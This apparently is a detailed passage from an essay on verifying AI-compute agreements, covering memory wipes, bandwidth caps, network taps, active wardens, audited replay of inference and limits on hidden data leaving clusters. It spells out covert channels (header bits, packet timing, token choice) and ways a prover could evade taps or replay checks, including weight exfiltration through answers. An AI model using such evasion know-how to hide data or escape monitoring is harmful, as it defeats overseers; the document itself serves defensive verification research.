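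Compressing a whole model 100-fold without ruining it is harder than compressing one update, so the second row favours the cheater. The third row comes from *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, which considers reinforcement learning split between monitored racks and a hidden site. The post assumes a cap of 100 kilobytes per second and still calls for wipes every few minutes. With a wipe every minute, only parts of about 5 megabytes could get through, and its author, Joshua Clymer, knows of nobody who has split a near-frontier model into parts that small. At 10 megabytes per second, a 3-gigabyte part arrives in five minutes, so wipes every few minutes would only just stop it from arriving whole.

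The wipe must also leave no room in the rack to hide a model. Clymer calculates that one gigabyte is about 0.005 percent of the GPU memory in a rack of 100 B100s, so a wipe has to cover more than 99.99 percent of that memory. Amodo Design's target of less than 1 gibibyte would roughly meet that requirement for a rack without disks. Clymer originally thought wipes might be impractical because nobody outside the manufacturer knows every place where a device stores data, but later became more optimistic that such measures could be developed on short notice.

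### Costs to honest operators

If a wipe takes 43 minutes, doing one after every 24 hours of service takes up 3 percent of a rack's time. Wiping after every four hours takes up 15 percent, and after every hour 42 percent. If the disks stay in the rack and a wipe takes 24 hours, wiping after every 24 hours of service halves the rack's output. Wipes every few minutes are practical only if they take seconds. Cutting the power would clear most working memory quickly, though traces can remain for a while. The verifier could also connect its own servers to the unused backend ports and fill the memory through them. At full rated speed, the ports of a Vera Rubin rack could receive 75 terabytes, enough to fill all its GPU and host memory, in about five seconds. But the servers that generate and check the data would probably need minutes.

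After each wipe, the rack has to reload its approved model, but the capped connection is too slow for this. At 125 kilobytes per second, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests equipment that opens a fast channel occasionally, for example every 48 hours. If anything other than approved weights gets through that channel, the cap and the wipe are no longer useful. The wipe also erases the KV caches of open conversations, so the rack has to recompute them when users return.

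Text users would barely notice the cap itself. A million tokens of text use a fifth of a second of the rack's allowance, but a million tokens of image-heavy input can use 15 seconds. Video is worse, because a rack with 72 GPUs could send only 16 streams at once at 5 megabits per second each.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests either limiting most racks to text and supervising the others more closely, or capping only what leaves a rack so that users can still send in images and video. Capping only outgoing data would help agents that need a constant view of a computer screen, but it would also let a cheater load new weights as fast as it liked. That would defeat the memory wipes in the reinforcement-learning case, where the results leave the rack as ordinary text.

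Operators would also have to change their serving software, which sometimes moves KV caches between racks over the backend network. They could keep each conversation on a single rack, or leave small groups of racks connected. If they left groups connected, the verifier would have to wipe all the racks in a group at once, and the group could train together at full speed until the next wipe.

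## Recording network traffic without a shared trusted chip

Wipes and caps make hidden training slower, but the verifier can't learn from them what a rack was doing. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* explains that a bandwidth limit restricts only the amount and rate of traffic. A *network tap*, a device that copies traffic from a link, also captures the content.

To keep the traffic's content secret, the tap sends the verifier only hashes, and the prover stores the traffic. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover must produce the matching data in an isolated audit room at the prover's site. Cankaya describes the principle as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after".

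This division keeps the device on the cable simple, because it records data without interpreting it. The complicated software runs later, on a tiny share of the data. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheater has to evade future detection methods as well as current ones.

### One request through the gateway

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives the most detailed design for such a tap, called the Secure Gateway Device. It sits on the frontend network, just inside the point where the data centre removes the encryption that protected a message on the internet. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a recipe:

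1. The request arrives encrypted, and the prover's own equipment decrypts it.
2. The Secure Gateway Device holds the packets briefly, rewrites parts of their headers, and releases them towards the GPUs on a fixed schedule.
3. It hashes the contents of the packets, without the headers.
4. The answer comes back through the device, which treats it in the same way.
5. The hashes go to the verifier over a separate fibre. The prover stores the request and the answer in full.

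The device rewrites headers because a sender can hide messages in them. Every connection has a port number, for example, and a client that chooses between ports 5000 and 5001 can transmit one bit per connection. At 1,000 requests per second, that comes to about 10 megabytes a day. When the data centre opens a connection itself, it can choose from about 28,000 ports, which is enough to transmit nearly 15 bits. The device replaces the port with a random number, records the original in a table, and restores it on the replies so that the connection still works. It does much the same with the number from which each connection starts counting its data, and it sets unused padding to zero. Security engineers call a device that cleans traffic like this an *active warden*.

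Sending packets on a fixed schedule prevents the prover from hiding messages in the gaps between them. The schedule adds perhaps 10 to 100 milliseconds of delay. For comparison, a model may take 30 milliseconds to produce one token. The prover could still hide some data in the words of the answer, which the schedule does not change.

The device doesn't detect where one answer ends and the next begins, so it hashes a fixed number of packets together. Suppose it hashes 150 packets at a time, each packet carries one token, and a 120-token answer is followed by a 70-token one. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash starts with the remaining 40. The prover has to keep an index of which answers fall under which hash so that it can reproduce them when challenged. Larger groups mean fewer hashes to store but more work per challenge. If a single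 hash covered a month, the prover would have to reproduce that whole month's traffic to answer a challenge.

If each hash covered only a few tokens, the verifier could guess the contents. A model has a vocabulary of around 200,000 tokens, so the verifier could identify a single token in a standard wrapper by hashing all 200,000 possibilities and finding the match. The paper calculates that a chip as fast as Bitcoin-mining hardware, computing 200 trillion hashes per second, could guess sequences of up to about seven tokens in a month, assuming 1,000 plausible candidates for each token. It therefore suggests sending at least ten tokens at a time.

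That seems too few to me, because ordinary text is more predictable than this. If each token has only ten likely candidates, ten tokens have ten billion combinations, which the same chip could try in less than a millisecond. Identifiers and timestamps in the wrapper would make guessing harder, but an operator might drop them to save space. Hashing 100 or more packets together is safer.

Some data centres encrypt their internal traffic. In that case, the device hashes the encrypted data, and the prover stores the keys so that the audit room can later decrypt a challenged record. This doesn't work if the keys exist only inside a trusted execution environment that discards them after use, because then even the prover can't read its own records. The related design in *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* also records commitments to encrypted traffic.

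The prover's archive would be large but affordable. For a site with 100,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* assumes 2,000 tokens per second from each GPU and 200 bytes per token, nearly all of which is wrapper. That produces 40 gigabytes per second, or 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives alone would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the site. With one hash per token, the verifier would need to store another 200 petabytes. Hashing packets in groups of 150 would cut this to about 1.3 petabytes. The prover could save far more space by storing only the tokens and rebuilding the wrappers when needed.

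### How each side checks the other's device

The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes. The prover needs to know that this processor sends out only the hashes, and the verifier needs to know that the prover hasn't altered them in transit.

The design meets both needs with *optical splitters*. In the simplest kind, the glass cores of two fibres are fused so that part of the light crosses from one to the other. An inspector can examine the joint under a microscope. The signal carrying the hashes then goes through three checks:

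- A splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the hash processor sends, to compare with hashes it has computed itself.
- The signal then enters a *re-timer* that belongs to the prover. It converts the light into electrical bits and sends them out again with its own laser, at fixed times. This removes anything the verifier's device might have encoded in the timing, brightness or wavelength of its light.
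- A second splitter, after the re-timer, sends a copy back to the verifier's processor, which confirms that the hashes are unchanged.

Cankaya calls this "watching the watchers" in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*. Each side relies only on its own processors and on glass that both can inspect. The device doesn't send the time it made each hash, because the last digits of a timestamp could hide data. Instead, both parties record when the hashes arrive.

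The prover also worries that a device in the path of all its traffic could change a prompt or a file. Splitters before and after the device let the prover compare what went in with what came out.

Some links, such as the one that brings the verifier's challenges into the audit room, must carry data in only one direction. The sending end can have a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end a sensor but no laser. An optical isolator between them blocks light travelling backwards, and the prover can add splitters to check that none gets through.

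It is less clear what should happen when the devices disagree. If the verifier's processor finds that the re-timer has changed a hash, it has to report this over a link that runs through that re-timer. The processor could sign the hashes so that the verifier would notice a change or a gap, but the signing key would have to stay secret inside the prover's building. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel among the open questions.

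### Random numbers that neither side controls

The prover and the verifier generate the random numbers for the headers together, using a *coin-flip protocol*. If either side chose the numbers alone, it could use them to send messages out. A fixed rule would make the numbers predictable, and an attacker who can predict them can hijack connections.

Each side's device picks a number in secret and sends the other a hash commitment to it. Once both have committed, they reveal their numbers and combine them with XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match:

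| | |
|---|---|
| Prover's number | 1011 |
| Verifier's number | 0110 |
| Result (XOR) | 1101 |

Suppose the prover wanted the result to be 0000. It would have had to commit to 0110, the verifier's number, before seeing it. After the reveal it knows which number it needed, but its commitment no longer allows a change. As long as one side picks at random, all 16 results are equally likely, whatever the other side does. (Numbers this short are easy to guess, so each side would also have to mix in a secret random string before hashing.)

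The party that reveals second can still see the result first and refuse to continue if the result is unfavorable. The parties would have to count refusals as faults and limit how many they accept.

The devices generate these numbers in bulk ahead of time, so the protocol doesn't delay packets. The warden has to use them strictly in order, and both sides can check through their splitters that it did.

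### From design to hardware

The Secure Gateway Device exists only as a design so far. Its designers expect the main cost of a demonstration model to be a small team of engineers for a few months, and parts to cost much less. The demonstration would need only one AI server, one gateway and one verification server.

The only working version the paper reports is a Python simulation that handled 39 megabits per second. The 100,000-GPU site sends out 320 gigabits per second, about 8,000 times as much. The paper argues that production software can close this gap, and cites a Google system in which one ordinary server processes 37 gigabits per second. Nine such servers could carry the site's traffic, although Google's system routes packets and doesn't have to satisfy two rival states. Researchers at Rice University built an active warden for 100-gigabit links from a programmable switch, but it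 assumes that one party trusts the device.

Recording traffic at these speeds is already routine elsewhere. Frankfurt's stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic for regulators. The devices are based on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the owner configures after manufacture.

In *Network Traffic Hashing*, Amodo Design later tested the hashing step on a 32-core server that received traffic over a 400-gigabit link and hashed each packet as it arrived. The faster hash functions kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or more, but none did with 512-byte packets, and streamed chatbot answers may come in even smaller ones. A specialised network processor from NVIDIA levelled off at about 162 gigabits per second because every packet had to cross its memory twice.

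The fastest functions in these tests, SipHash and AES-GMAC, use a secret key. Amodo Design sees this as a possible advantage, since only the verifier's device could then produce valid hashes. In the Secure Gateway Device, however, the prover would need the key to recompute the hashes and check for leaks. A prover with the key might be able to construct two records with the same hash, which these functions aren't designed to prevent. BLAKE3, which needs no key, kept up only with 9,000-byte packets.

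Amodo Design concludes that a system with more than 10,000 links would probably need FPGAs or custom chips. In theory, these are fast enough. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that an FPGA costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits per second using 13 percent of its circuits. Nobody appears to have built the complete gateway. Amodo Design has yet to build its planned FPGA prototype, and Cankaya knows of no active warden built directly into an FPGA.

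### Where to put the taps

A verifier could place taps at the edge of the building, at each group of servers, or on the links between GPUs. Cankaya estimates the cost of parts for several positions in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, mostly for sites built from *pods* of 256 H100s, at about $12 million per pod. The figure for a tap at each pod is rough and allows $10,000 per device.

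| Position | What the tap sees | Parts, as share of site cost |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the building | Everything that enters or leaves | under 0.01% |
| Frontend link of each pod | The same, separately for each pod | about 0.1% |
| Storage network | Models and data loaded, checkpoints saved | 0.3–0.8% |
| Backend network | Samples of the numbers GPUs exchange | 0.2–1.5% |

Recording traffic at the site's edge is cheap because little traffic crosses it. A pod serving a language model at full capacity produces about 385,000 tokens per second, which is less than 1 gigabit per second even with the wrappers. A site with 200,000 GPUs therefore sends out about 600 gigabits per second. Real traffic also includes file transfers, logs and administrators' sessions, but Cankaya had no data on how much. The cost estimate allows for 100 times the calculated traffic and comes to $885,000, for a site worth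 $9.3 billion.

In principle, a network tap at the edge is enough, because every instruction to the GPUs and every result has to pass through that point. But the tap doesn't stop the GPUs from doing hidden work together, and a prover could still benefit from that work if it found a way to smuggle out small results.

If each pod has a tap and the pods have no other connection, two of them can't train a model together without sending their updates through a tap, and the verifier can tell which pod of 256 GPUs produced an answer. This setup suits inference because a large model fits within one pod. Declared training across many pods needs the backend network, so the verifier would have to draw the boundary around the whole training cluster or tap the backend as well.

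A tap on the storage network would show when a pod loads a model that isn't on the approved list. Storage traffic comes in bursts, and DeepSeek's storage system, for example, averages about 3 gigabytes per second but peaks at about 40. Several pods can therefore share a set of hash processors, as long as they don't all load models at the same time.

The backend carries far too much traffic to record all of it. The links from one pod to the others can carry about 205 terabits per second in both directions combined. Cankaya suggests putting a splitter on each of these fibres and using an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen fibre at a time to a recorder. The equipment to record 0.01 percent of the traffic would cost about $25,000 per pod. If a hidden job produced 1 percent of the traffic, 300 random samples would have a 95 percent chance of catching some of it.

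The samples need different handling from frontend traffic. A prover can't store everything its GPUs exchange, and if it recomputes a gradient, the last digits may differ, which changes the hash completely. The recorder might therefore have to keep the sampled numbers themselves rather than a hash. The prover would also have to label its traffic with the job, layer and training step, so the verifier knows what to compare each sample with.

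Splitters also take light from the working link, typically 5 or 10 percent. Links between pods usually work despite this loss, but many of the shorter links inside a pod wouldn't unless the operator replaced the parts that send and receive the light. Even between pods, some links may already receive barely enough light. Measurements of Meta's equipment show a wide spread in how much light arrives, and Cankaya expects a 10 percent split to cause noticeably more failures across a large site.

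Inside a rack, NVLink runs over copper, which no passive device can split. Tapping it would require help from the company that makes the switches or the signal repeaters, and production could not start for at least a year. As racks grow, more traffic will stay inside them and go unrecorded. Cankaya expects that a planned NVIDIA rack with 576 GPUs could train what counted as a frontier model in early 2026 without any traffic leaving the rack. The verifier would then depend on the storage and frontend taps.

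The supply of optical switches also limits backend taps. At one switch per 256 GPUs, covering the world's stock of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026 would take about 59,000 switches, and manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023. Cankaya therefore proposes starting with edge taps, adding storage taps within about a year, and adding backend taps over several years. That order seems sensible because edge taps give the most evidence for the least money and can use existing hardware.

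### Keeping the taps the only way out

Taps also depend on guarded premises. If a cable bypasses the taps, the hashes will still match the prover's records, but the records will be incomplete. The cost estimates above leave out the guards, cameras and inspections needed to prevent this.

Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, the taps' cabling, and everyone who enters, including which machines they touch. Inspectors would examine randomly chosen splitters and other optical parts, in a laboratory if necessary, so technicians should be able to swap these parts without shutting anything down. Many data centres also have a separate network for restarting and configuring machines, which would need taps too. Radio signals, sound and power lines can carry some data past a tap, so the site would also need shielding, filters and sensors.

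If the taps are at the edge of the building, inspectors only need to guard the outside. If there is a tap at each pod, they also have to watch the space between pods, because a technician could connect two pods with a spare cable. One 400-gigabit cable can carry a one-terabyte model in 20 seconds.

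## Recomputing a random sample of the declared work

A tap records what crossed a cable, but not how the cluster produced it. A prover could label the output of a hidden job as chatbot answers, and every hash would still match the prover's archive. To test the label, the verifier can pick recorded answers at random and recompute them on the declared model. If the results differ, either the record is false or it omits something about the original run.

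### How many records to check

Sampling records follows the same rule as Shavit's chip inspections. If a fraction *p* of the prover's records is false, *n* records chosen at random are all true with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 0.1 percent of the records are false, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one false record. So after 3,000 clean checks, the verifier can say with 95 percent confidence that less than 0.1 percent of the records are false. As a rule of thumb, after *n* clean checks the verifier can say with the same confidence that the false share is below 3/*n*.

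The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,000 checks work as well for a fleet of a million GPUs as for a single rack. But they limit only the share of records that are false, so the number of false records that could go undetected grows with the total. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) uses traffic figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to AI models and handles about 2 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 330 million requests of 6,000 tokens each. If 0.1 percent of those requests were false, that would be 330,000 a day. To have a 95 percent chance of catching a prover that falsified only 1,000 a day, the verifier would need about a million checks.

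The checks take far less compute than the work they cover. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya estimates that recomputing 3,200 requests takes 3.8 × 10^18 operations, about a hundred-thousandth of OpenRouter's daily total. One Rubin GPU running at 40 percent of its rated speed would need about nine minutes.

However, this estimate assumes the 3,200 requests come from only 50 batches of 64. A prover could concentrate its false records in a few batches. If 0.1 percent of batches were entirely false, checking 50 would catch the prover only 5 percent of the time. The verifier should instead pick one request from each of about 3,000 batches.

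The formula also requires the prover to commit to its records before it can know which ones the verifier will pick. A record that the prover can't produce has to count as false, because otherwise the prover could discard the records that would fail. Random selection also protects the prover, since a verifier that chose freely could target particular hours or customers. The two sides could draw the sample with the coin-flip protocol described earlier.

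Finally, the formula assumes that replaying a false record always exposes it. That reliability depends on whether an honest rerun gives exactly the same numbers.

### Why an honest rerun can differ

Computers round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example in which adding the same eight numbers in different orders produced 102 different sums.

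Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results each time. Variation in a language model's answers is often attributed to the GPU's many cores finishing in an unpredictable order and adding their results as they finish. Some GPU programs do work this way, using an instruction called an *atomic add*, but the lab points out that language models rarely need atomic adds to produce text.

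The usual cause is batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. A GPU runs each operation with a small program called a *kernel*, and the serving software chooses kernels and their settings partly by batch size. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums, but in a small one that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each long sum among several cores and add the partial sums at the end. This changes the order of addition, and therefore the rounding. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the differences look random to them.

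Most of these differences are tiny, but a model chooses each token by comparing scores, so a tiny difference can change the choice when two scores are nearly tied. Later tokens depend on the changed one, so the texts diverge. In a test cited in DiFR, Thinking Machines Lab ran the same prompt through one large model 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different answers. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

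### Making replay exact

One solution is to use *batch-invariant* kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. Early versions were slow. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of 61.5 percent for Thinking Machines Lab's first version and 34 percent for the later version in SGLang, a widely used serving program.

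More recent figures are much lower. *Native Interaction Models* (2026) reports an overhead below 5 percent for Thinking Machines Lab's kernels in a system that matches training and inference bit for bit. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company's technical report on its model, describes the overhead as minimal, and as negligible during text generation. It also states that giving up split sums in most cases may reduce performance.

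The best independent comparison is probably by Xin and colleagues, who served two open models on four H100s. With settings tuned to the load, their system took 4 to 17 percent longer per token than the standard software. The deterministic modes built into two popular serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the batch shape fixed instead of changing the kernels, and measured 5.4 to 6.9 percent extra latency. An honest operator might therefore lose 5 to 15 percent, though nobody outside the AI companies has measured this on a frontier cluster.

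The alternative is to keep the fast kernels and record what determined the order of addition. Cankaya ran unmodified serving software on several types of NVIDIA GPU and found that reruns matched bit for bit if these were the same:

- the GPU model
- the exact weights, in the format the operator used
- how the operator split the model across GPUs
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each step

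Only the batch size changes while the system is running, and recording it takes one number per step. If the software processes prompts and generates answers in the same step, the log must also include the length of each request. Different cards of the same model gave identical results, and the text of the other requests in the batch made no difference. But in some mixture-of-experts models, the other requests can affect which experts process a token, so recording whole batches would be safer.

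The exceptions were a few models with weights compressed to small integers. One of them, Kimi-K2-Thinking, gave different results on repeated runs because of how its software unpacked the weights. Cankaya traced the same problem in another model to a kernel that used atomic adds, and switching to a different kernel fixed it.

The verifier may not need the same GPUs as the operator. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates every rounding step of four NVIDIA GPU models. For one attention block of a 4-billion-parameter model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. Since the text of other requests in a batch doesn't affect a request's result, such a program should be able to recompute one request without the rest of its batch. So far it covers only dense models, in which every weight is used for every token, whereas most frontier models are mixture-of-experts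 models.

Unlike batch-invariant kernels, ordinary kernels can also help reveal work that a prover hides by adding undeclared requests to a declared batch. The extra requests can change the rounding of the declared answers, so replay at the declared batch size fails. With batch-invariant kernels, the answers are the same with or without the extra requests. This check isn't reliable, though. In Cankaya's tests, batches of four and five sometimes gave identical results, and for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting how the model processed the prompt.

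Training is harder to replay because the step that computes gradients often uses atomic adds. Deterministic alternatives exist, and *ReplayAudit* (2026) tested one on fine-tuning runs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. All 2,100 replayed steps matched exactly, and the deterministic arithmetic made training about 9 to 13 percent slower.

In one of these runs, the auditor replayed 300 steps as 60 separate intervals, each starting from a saved checkpoint. This suggests a way to check a transcript without repeating the whole training run, a problem Shavit left open in 2023. If the prover commits to regular checkpoints, the verifier can sample intervals between them. A trillion-parameter model has roughly 16 terabytes of training state, so a thousand checkpoints would need 16 petabytes of storage, which a large operator can afford. But replaying one interval of a frontier run may take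 thousands of GPUs minutes or hours, so the verifier could check far fewer training intervals than chatbot answers.

### Checks that tolerate small differences

When the verifier can't reproduce the original conditions, it has to decide how large a difference in results could arise without cheating. In *TOPLOC* (2025), the prover records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer every 32 tokens and packs them into 258 bytes. Storing the full layer would take about a thousand times as much space. The verifier later runs the model over the whole text in one pass and compares its values with the recorded ones.

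The computer stores each value in a form of scientific notation, with an exponent for its rough size and a mantissa for its digits. A record fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average. Honest runs across different GPUs and attention kernels had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Adding hidden instructions to the prompt caused at least 67 mismatches, and using a different model caused at least 125. The tests covered four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, raised no false alarms and missed no cheating.

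That zero is encouraging, but the test cases were fairly easy. *TOPLOC* warns that slight fine-tuning would be much harder to detect, and that 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic are hard to tell apart. More seriously, the recorded values show only that the declared model processed the text. A model that needs less compute could have written the text, or the prover could have encoded the results of a hidden job in it. The prover could then run the declared model over the finished text once and record valid values.

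*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check how the model chose each token. A language model gives every possible token a score. Many serving programs then add random noise to the scores and output the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a random-number generator, so anyone who knows its starting seed can reproduce it. The verifier runs the model over the prompt and answer, adds the same noise, and measures how far the recorded token's total falls below the highest total.

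Suppose the verifier's totals are 7.31 for "cat", 7.30 for "dog" and 4.00 for "fish". If the prover recorded "dog", the gap from the highest total is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it recorded "fish", the gap is 3.31, and rounding almost certainly can't explain that. The prover has to commit to the seed in advance, because otherwise it could search for one that fits the text it wants to send.

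Karvonen and colleagues tested this method, Token-DiFR, on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each of nine setups. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The method needed as few as 300 tokens to detect that a provider had compressed the weights to 4 bits, with an AUC above 0.999 (1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance). Detecting 8-bit compression of the KV cache alone typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

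These results allow false alarms in up to 1 percent of honest cases. That rate is acceptable for a customer who suspects a provider of using a cheaper model for everything, because the evidence accumulates over many answers, but it is too high for an audit meant to find rare false records. In a sample of 3,000 records, it would produce about 30 false alarms, while a prover that falsified 0.1 percent of its records would have only about three false ones in the sample. The verifier could set a stricter threshold, but an average answer has only about 600 tokens, too few to reveal the subtler changes.

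The verifier's hardware also matters. For the 30-billion-parameter model, Karvonen and colleagues could use their standard score to reliably detect a small change in the amount of random noise when the verifier's hardware and software matched the provider's, but not when they accepted results from several GPU types as honest. They haven't tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check.

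A second method from the same paper, Activation-DiFR, works more like *TOPLOC*. It compresses the model's internal values with a random projection, and can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens while using 25 to 75 percent less data than earlier methods. But it can't check how the model chose its tokens, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods for the most critical applications.

In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), Pal, Zahran and colleagues hide a few test tokens in an encrypted prompt and compare the model's scores for them with stored scores. Rounding changed the scores by at most 11 on their measure, while a single step of fine-tuning changed them by at least 471. That gap is much wider than the one *TOPLOC* found, but the method depends on encrypted inference, which is still slow. *IMMACULATE* (2026) has the server prove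 cryptographically how far its answers to a random sample of requests were from those of the claimed model.

For an agreement between states, exact replay seems preferable to any of these tolerant methods. The parties can require operators to log batch sizes and keep their software, which an ordinary customer can't demand. A tolerance also leaves the prover some choice over its output, which it could use to hide data. The tolerant methods would still be useful where records are incomplete, or for a first look at a failed check.

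### Who owns the replay machine

The verifier gets the most information if it trusts the replay machine. It can then inspect the program, check the weights' hash against the approved list, and be sure the machine ran them. But the machine has to hold the prover's weights, code and customers' messages in readable form, and the prover has no reason to trust it.

Isolating the machine would protect the weights better than it would protect short secrets. A hidden channel carrying only one kilobit per second would leak a 10-kilobyte description of a new training method in 80 seconds.

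If the prover owns the replay machine, it doesn't have to reveal its secrets, but the verifier can check only whether the inputs and outputs match the commitments and how much data and computing the replay needed. These checks are enough for compartmentalization as long as the prover committed to the weights and code before the original requests arrived. Otherwise, the code could contain the answers.

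The verifier may not have an accelerator that even it fully trusts. Cankaya therefore proposes splitting the work between a simple, trusted *instructor* and a fast, untrusted *executor*:

1. The instructor receives a record and checks it against the prover's commitments.
2. It sends the executor the inputs, but not the result that the prover claims.
3. The executor runs the model and returns its own result.
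4. The instructor compares the two.

The executor has to do the computation because it doesn't know the claimed result and so can't simply repeat it. The instructor only needs to check hashes, pass on data and compare bits, so its circuits can be simple enough to examine closely.

This arrangement conflicts with a common shortcut that shows the executor the answer. *TOPLOC* and DiFR save time by running the model over the finished answer in one pass, which Karvonen and colleagues say is often three to five times faster than generating it token by token. The instructor could give the executor the text and withhold only a hash of the model's internal values, which the executor could hardly guess. For the hash to match, the single pass and the original generation must add numbers in the same order, which ordinary software doesn't guarantee. A hash of internal values alone would also have the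 same weakness as *TOPLOC*, so the instructor would still have to check how the model chose each token.

The executor must also get no help from any other source. If the prover gave it a hidden copy of the model that actually produced the answers, it could run that model instead of the declared one and return a matching result. To prevent this, the verifier could wipe the executor's memory before each audit and keep it disconnected from everything except the instructor.

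Each side can run its own instructor and executor on the same record and compare its result with the other's. A faulty or malicious machine on one side then causes a visible disagreement instead of deciding the outcome alone. The machines should come from different suppliers and share as little software as possible, since a shared flaw could make them produce the same wrong answer.

These cross-checks are another reason to want exact replay. *EigenAI* (2026), a design for checking AI services by having others rerun their work, relies on bit-exact results so that an equality test can settle a dispute. If two machines could do the same work correctly and still give slightly different answers, either side could blame a mismatch on rounding.

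### Auditing after the fact

Unlike a timed challenge, replay has no deadline. Once the prover has committed to its records, the verifier can take its sample days or months later and recompute it on slow machines. Cankaya calculates that recomputing the daily sample of 3,200 requests over 24 hours requires an average of 44 trillion operations per second. A current server processor has a rated peak of about 27 trillion. However, imitating a GPU's rounding adds work, and larger samples or longer conversations could require hundreds of processors.

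The prover has to keep everything needed for the replay, including traffic, weights and old software. Old software is needed because results can change between versions. Cankaya found that the model's internal values differed by 1 to 5 percent between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of NVIDIA's CUDA software. The verifier also needs access to the old GPU models, or a program that imitates them, for as long as it may want to check the records.

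Storing the weights is easy for a model that rarely changes, but a reinforcement-learning run that updates a trillion-parameter model every ten minutes produces about 4 petabytes of weights a month, at one byte per weight. If the training is also deterministic, the prover could save only some versions and recreate the others from its training records.

The parties also have to agree on how long the prover keeps its records, since it can safely delete evidence of cheating after that. Audits still need to be frequent even if the records are kept for a long time. If the verifier checks once every three months, a prover could finish a 30-day training run and start using the model before the first check. Small daily samples would give the prover less time before a check, and the verifier could still use the archived records for a larger investigation if a sample failed.

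## Measuring output that no declared computation explains

A replay check that tolerates small differences leaves the prover some choice over its output, and the prover could use that choice to send out the results of a hidden job. The verifier can't tell whether this is happening, but it can calculate the most data that could have left this way.

The quantity to measure is *unexplained information*, the part of a cluster's output that no declared computation predicts. Suppose the verifier recomputes an answer and finds that a permitted computation would have produced the recorded token with probability *q*. On average, such a token carries at most about

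−log₂(*q*) bits

from any other source. Probabilities add up to 1, so no more than 1/*q* tokens can have a probability of *q* or higher. If *q* is 1/8, the prover had at most eight choices that were at least this likely, and a choice among eight conveys three bits. If *q* is 1, the prover had no choice and the token conveys nothing.

If a model gives the two-token answer "Good morning", with a probability of 0.5 for "Good" and 0.25 for "morning" after "Good", the tokens carry up to 1 + 2 = 3 bits. A verifier that knows the seed can reproduce the random noise behind most of this uncertainty, leaving only doubt caused by rounding. If the verifier's probabilities for the two tokens then rise to 0.99 and 0.98, the limit falls to about 0.04 bits.

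This works only if the prover can't choose the seed, since a freely chosen seed is itself unexplained information. The two sides could use the coin-flip protocol to generate seeds together.

### An interlock around each node

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 workshop paper, bases its verification scheme on this measure. The scheme isolates the prover's compute nodes so that all their traffic passes through a device called a verifier interlock, which records commitments to the encrypted traffic. The verifier occasionally picks an output at random, and the prover must then show that a permitted computation predicts it well from the inputs that the interlock recorded. A better prediction leaves less room in the output for results from undeclared work.

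The recomputation must not expose the prover's secrets, and the paper offers three ways to do it. The prover can recompute the output inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, which should let the verifier ensure that the prover's machine gets no outside help. The verifier can instead recompute it inside an enclosure that the prover controls, so that the prover can stop secrets from getting out. The third way is a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that the computation was correct and reveal nothing else. Neither side has to trust the other's hardware. The scheme is still a design, with a plan for a prototype.

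The limit can be tighter when honest output is more predictable. The best measurements of this predictability come from work on a different problem, the theft of model weights.

### How much freedom rounding leaves

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has taken over a company's inference server and wants to send out the model's weights in ordinary answers. In the paper's design, the company logs every request, answer and seed, and an isolated verification server rechecks a random sample.

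They assume that the logs and the verification server are trustworthy, that every answer belongs to a recorded request, and that the attacker has no other way to send data out. A company can try to ensure all this for itself. Under a compute agreement, the operator is the suspect, so the verifier would need taps, guarded premises and its own means of replay to justify the same assumptions.

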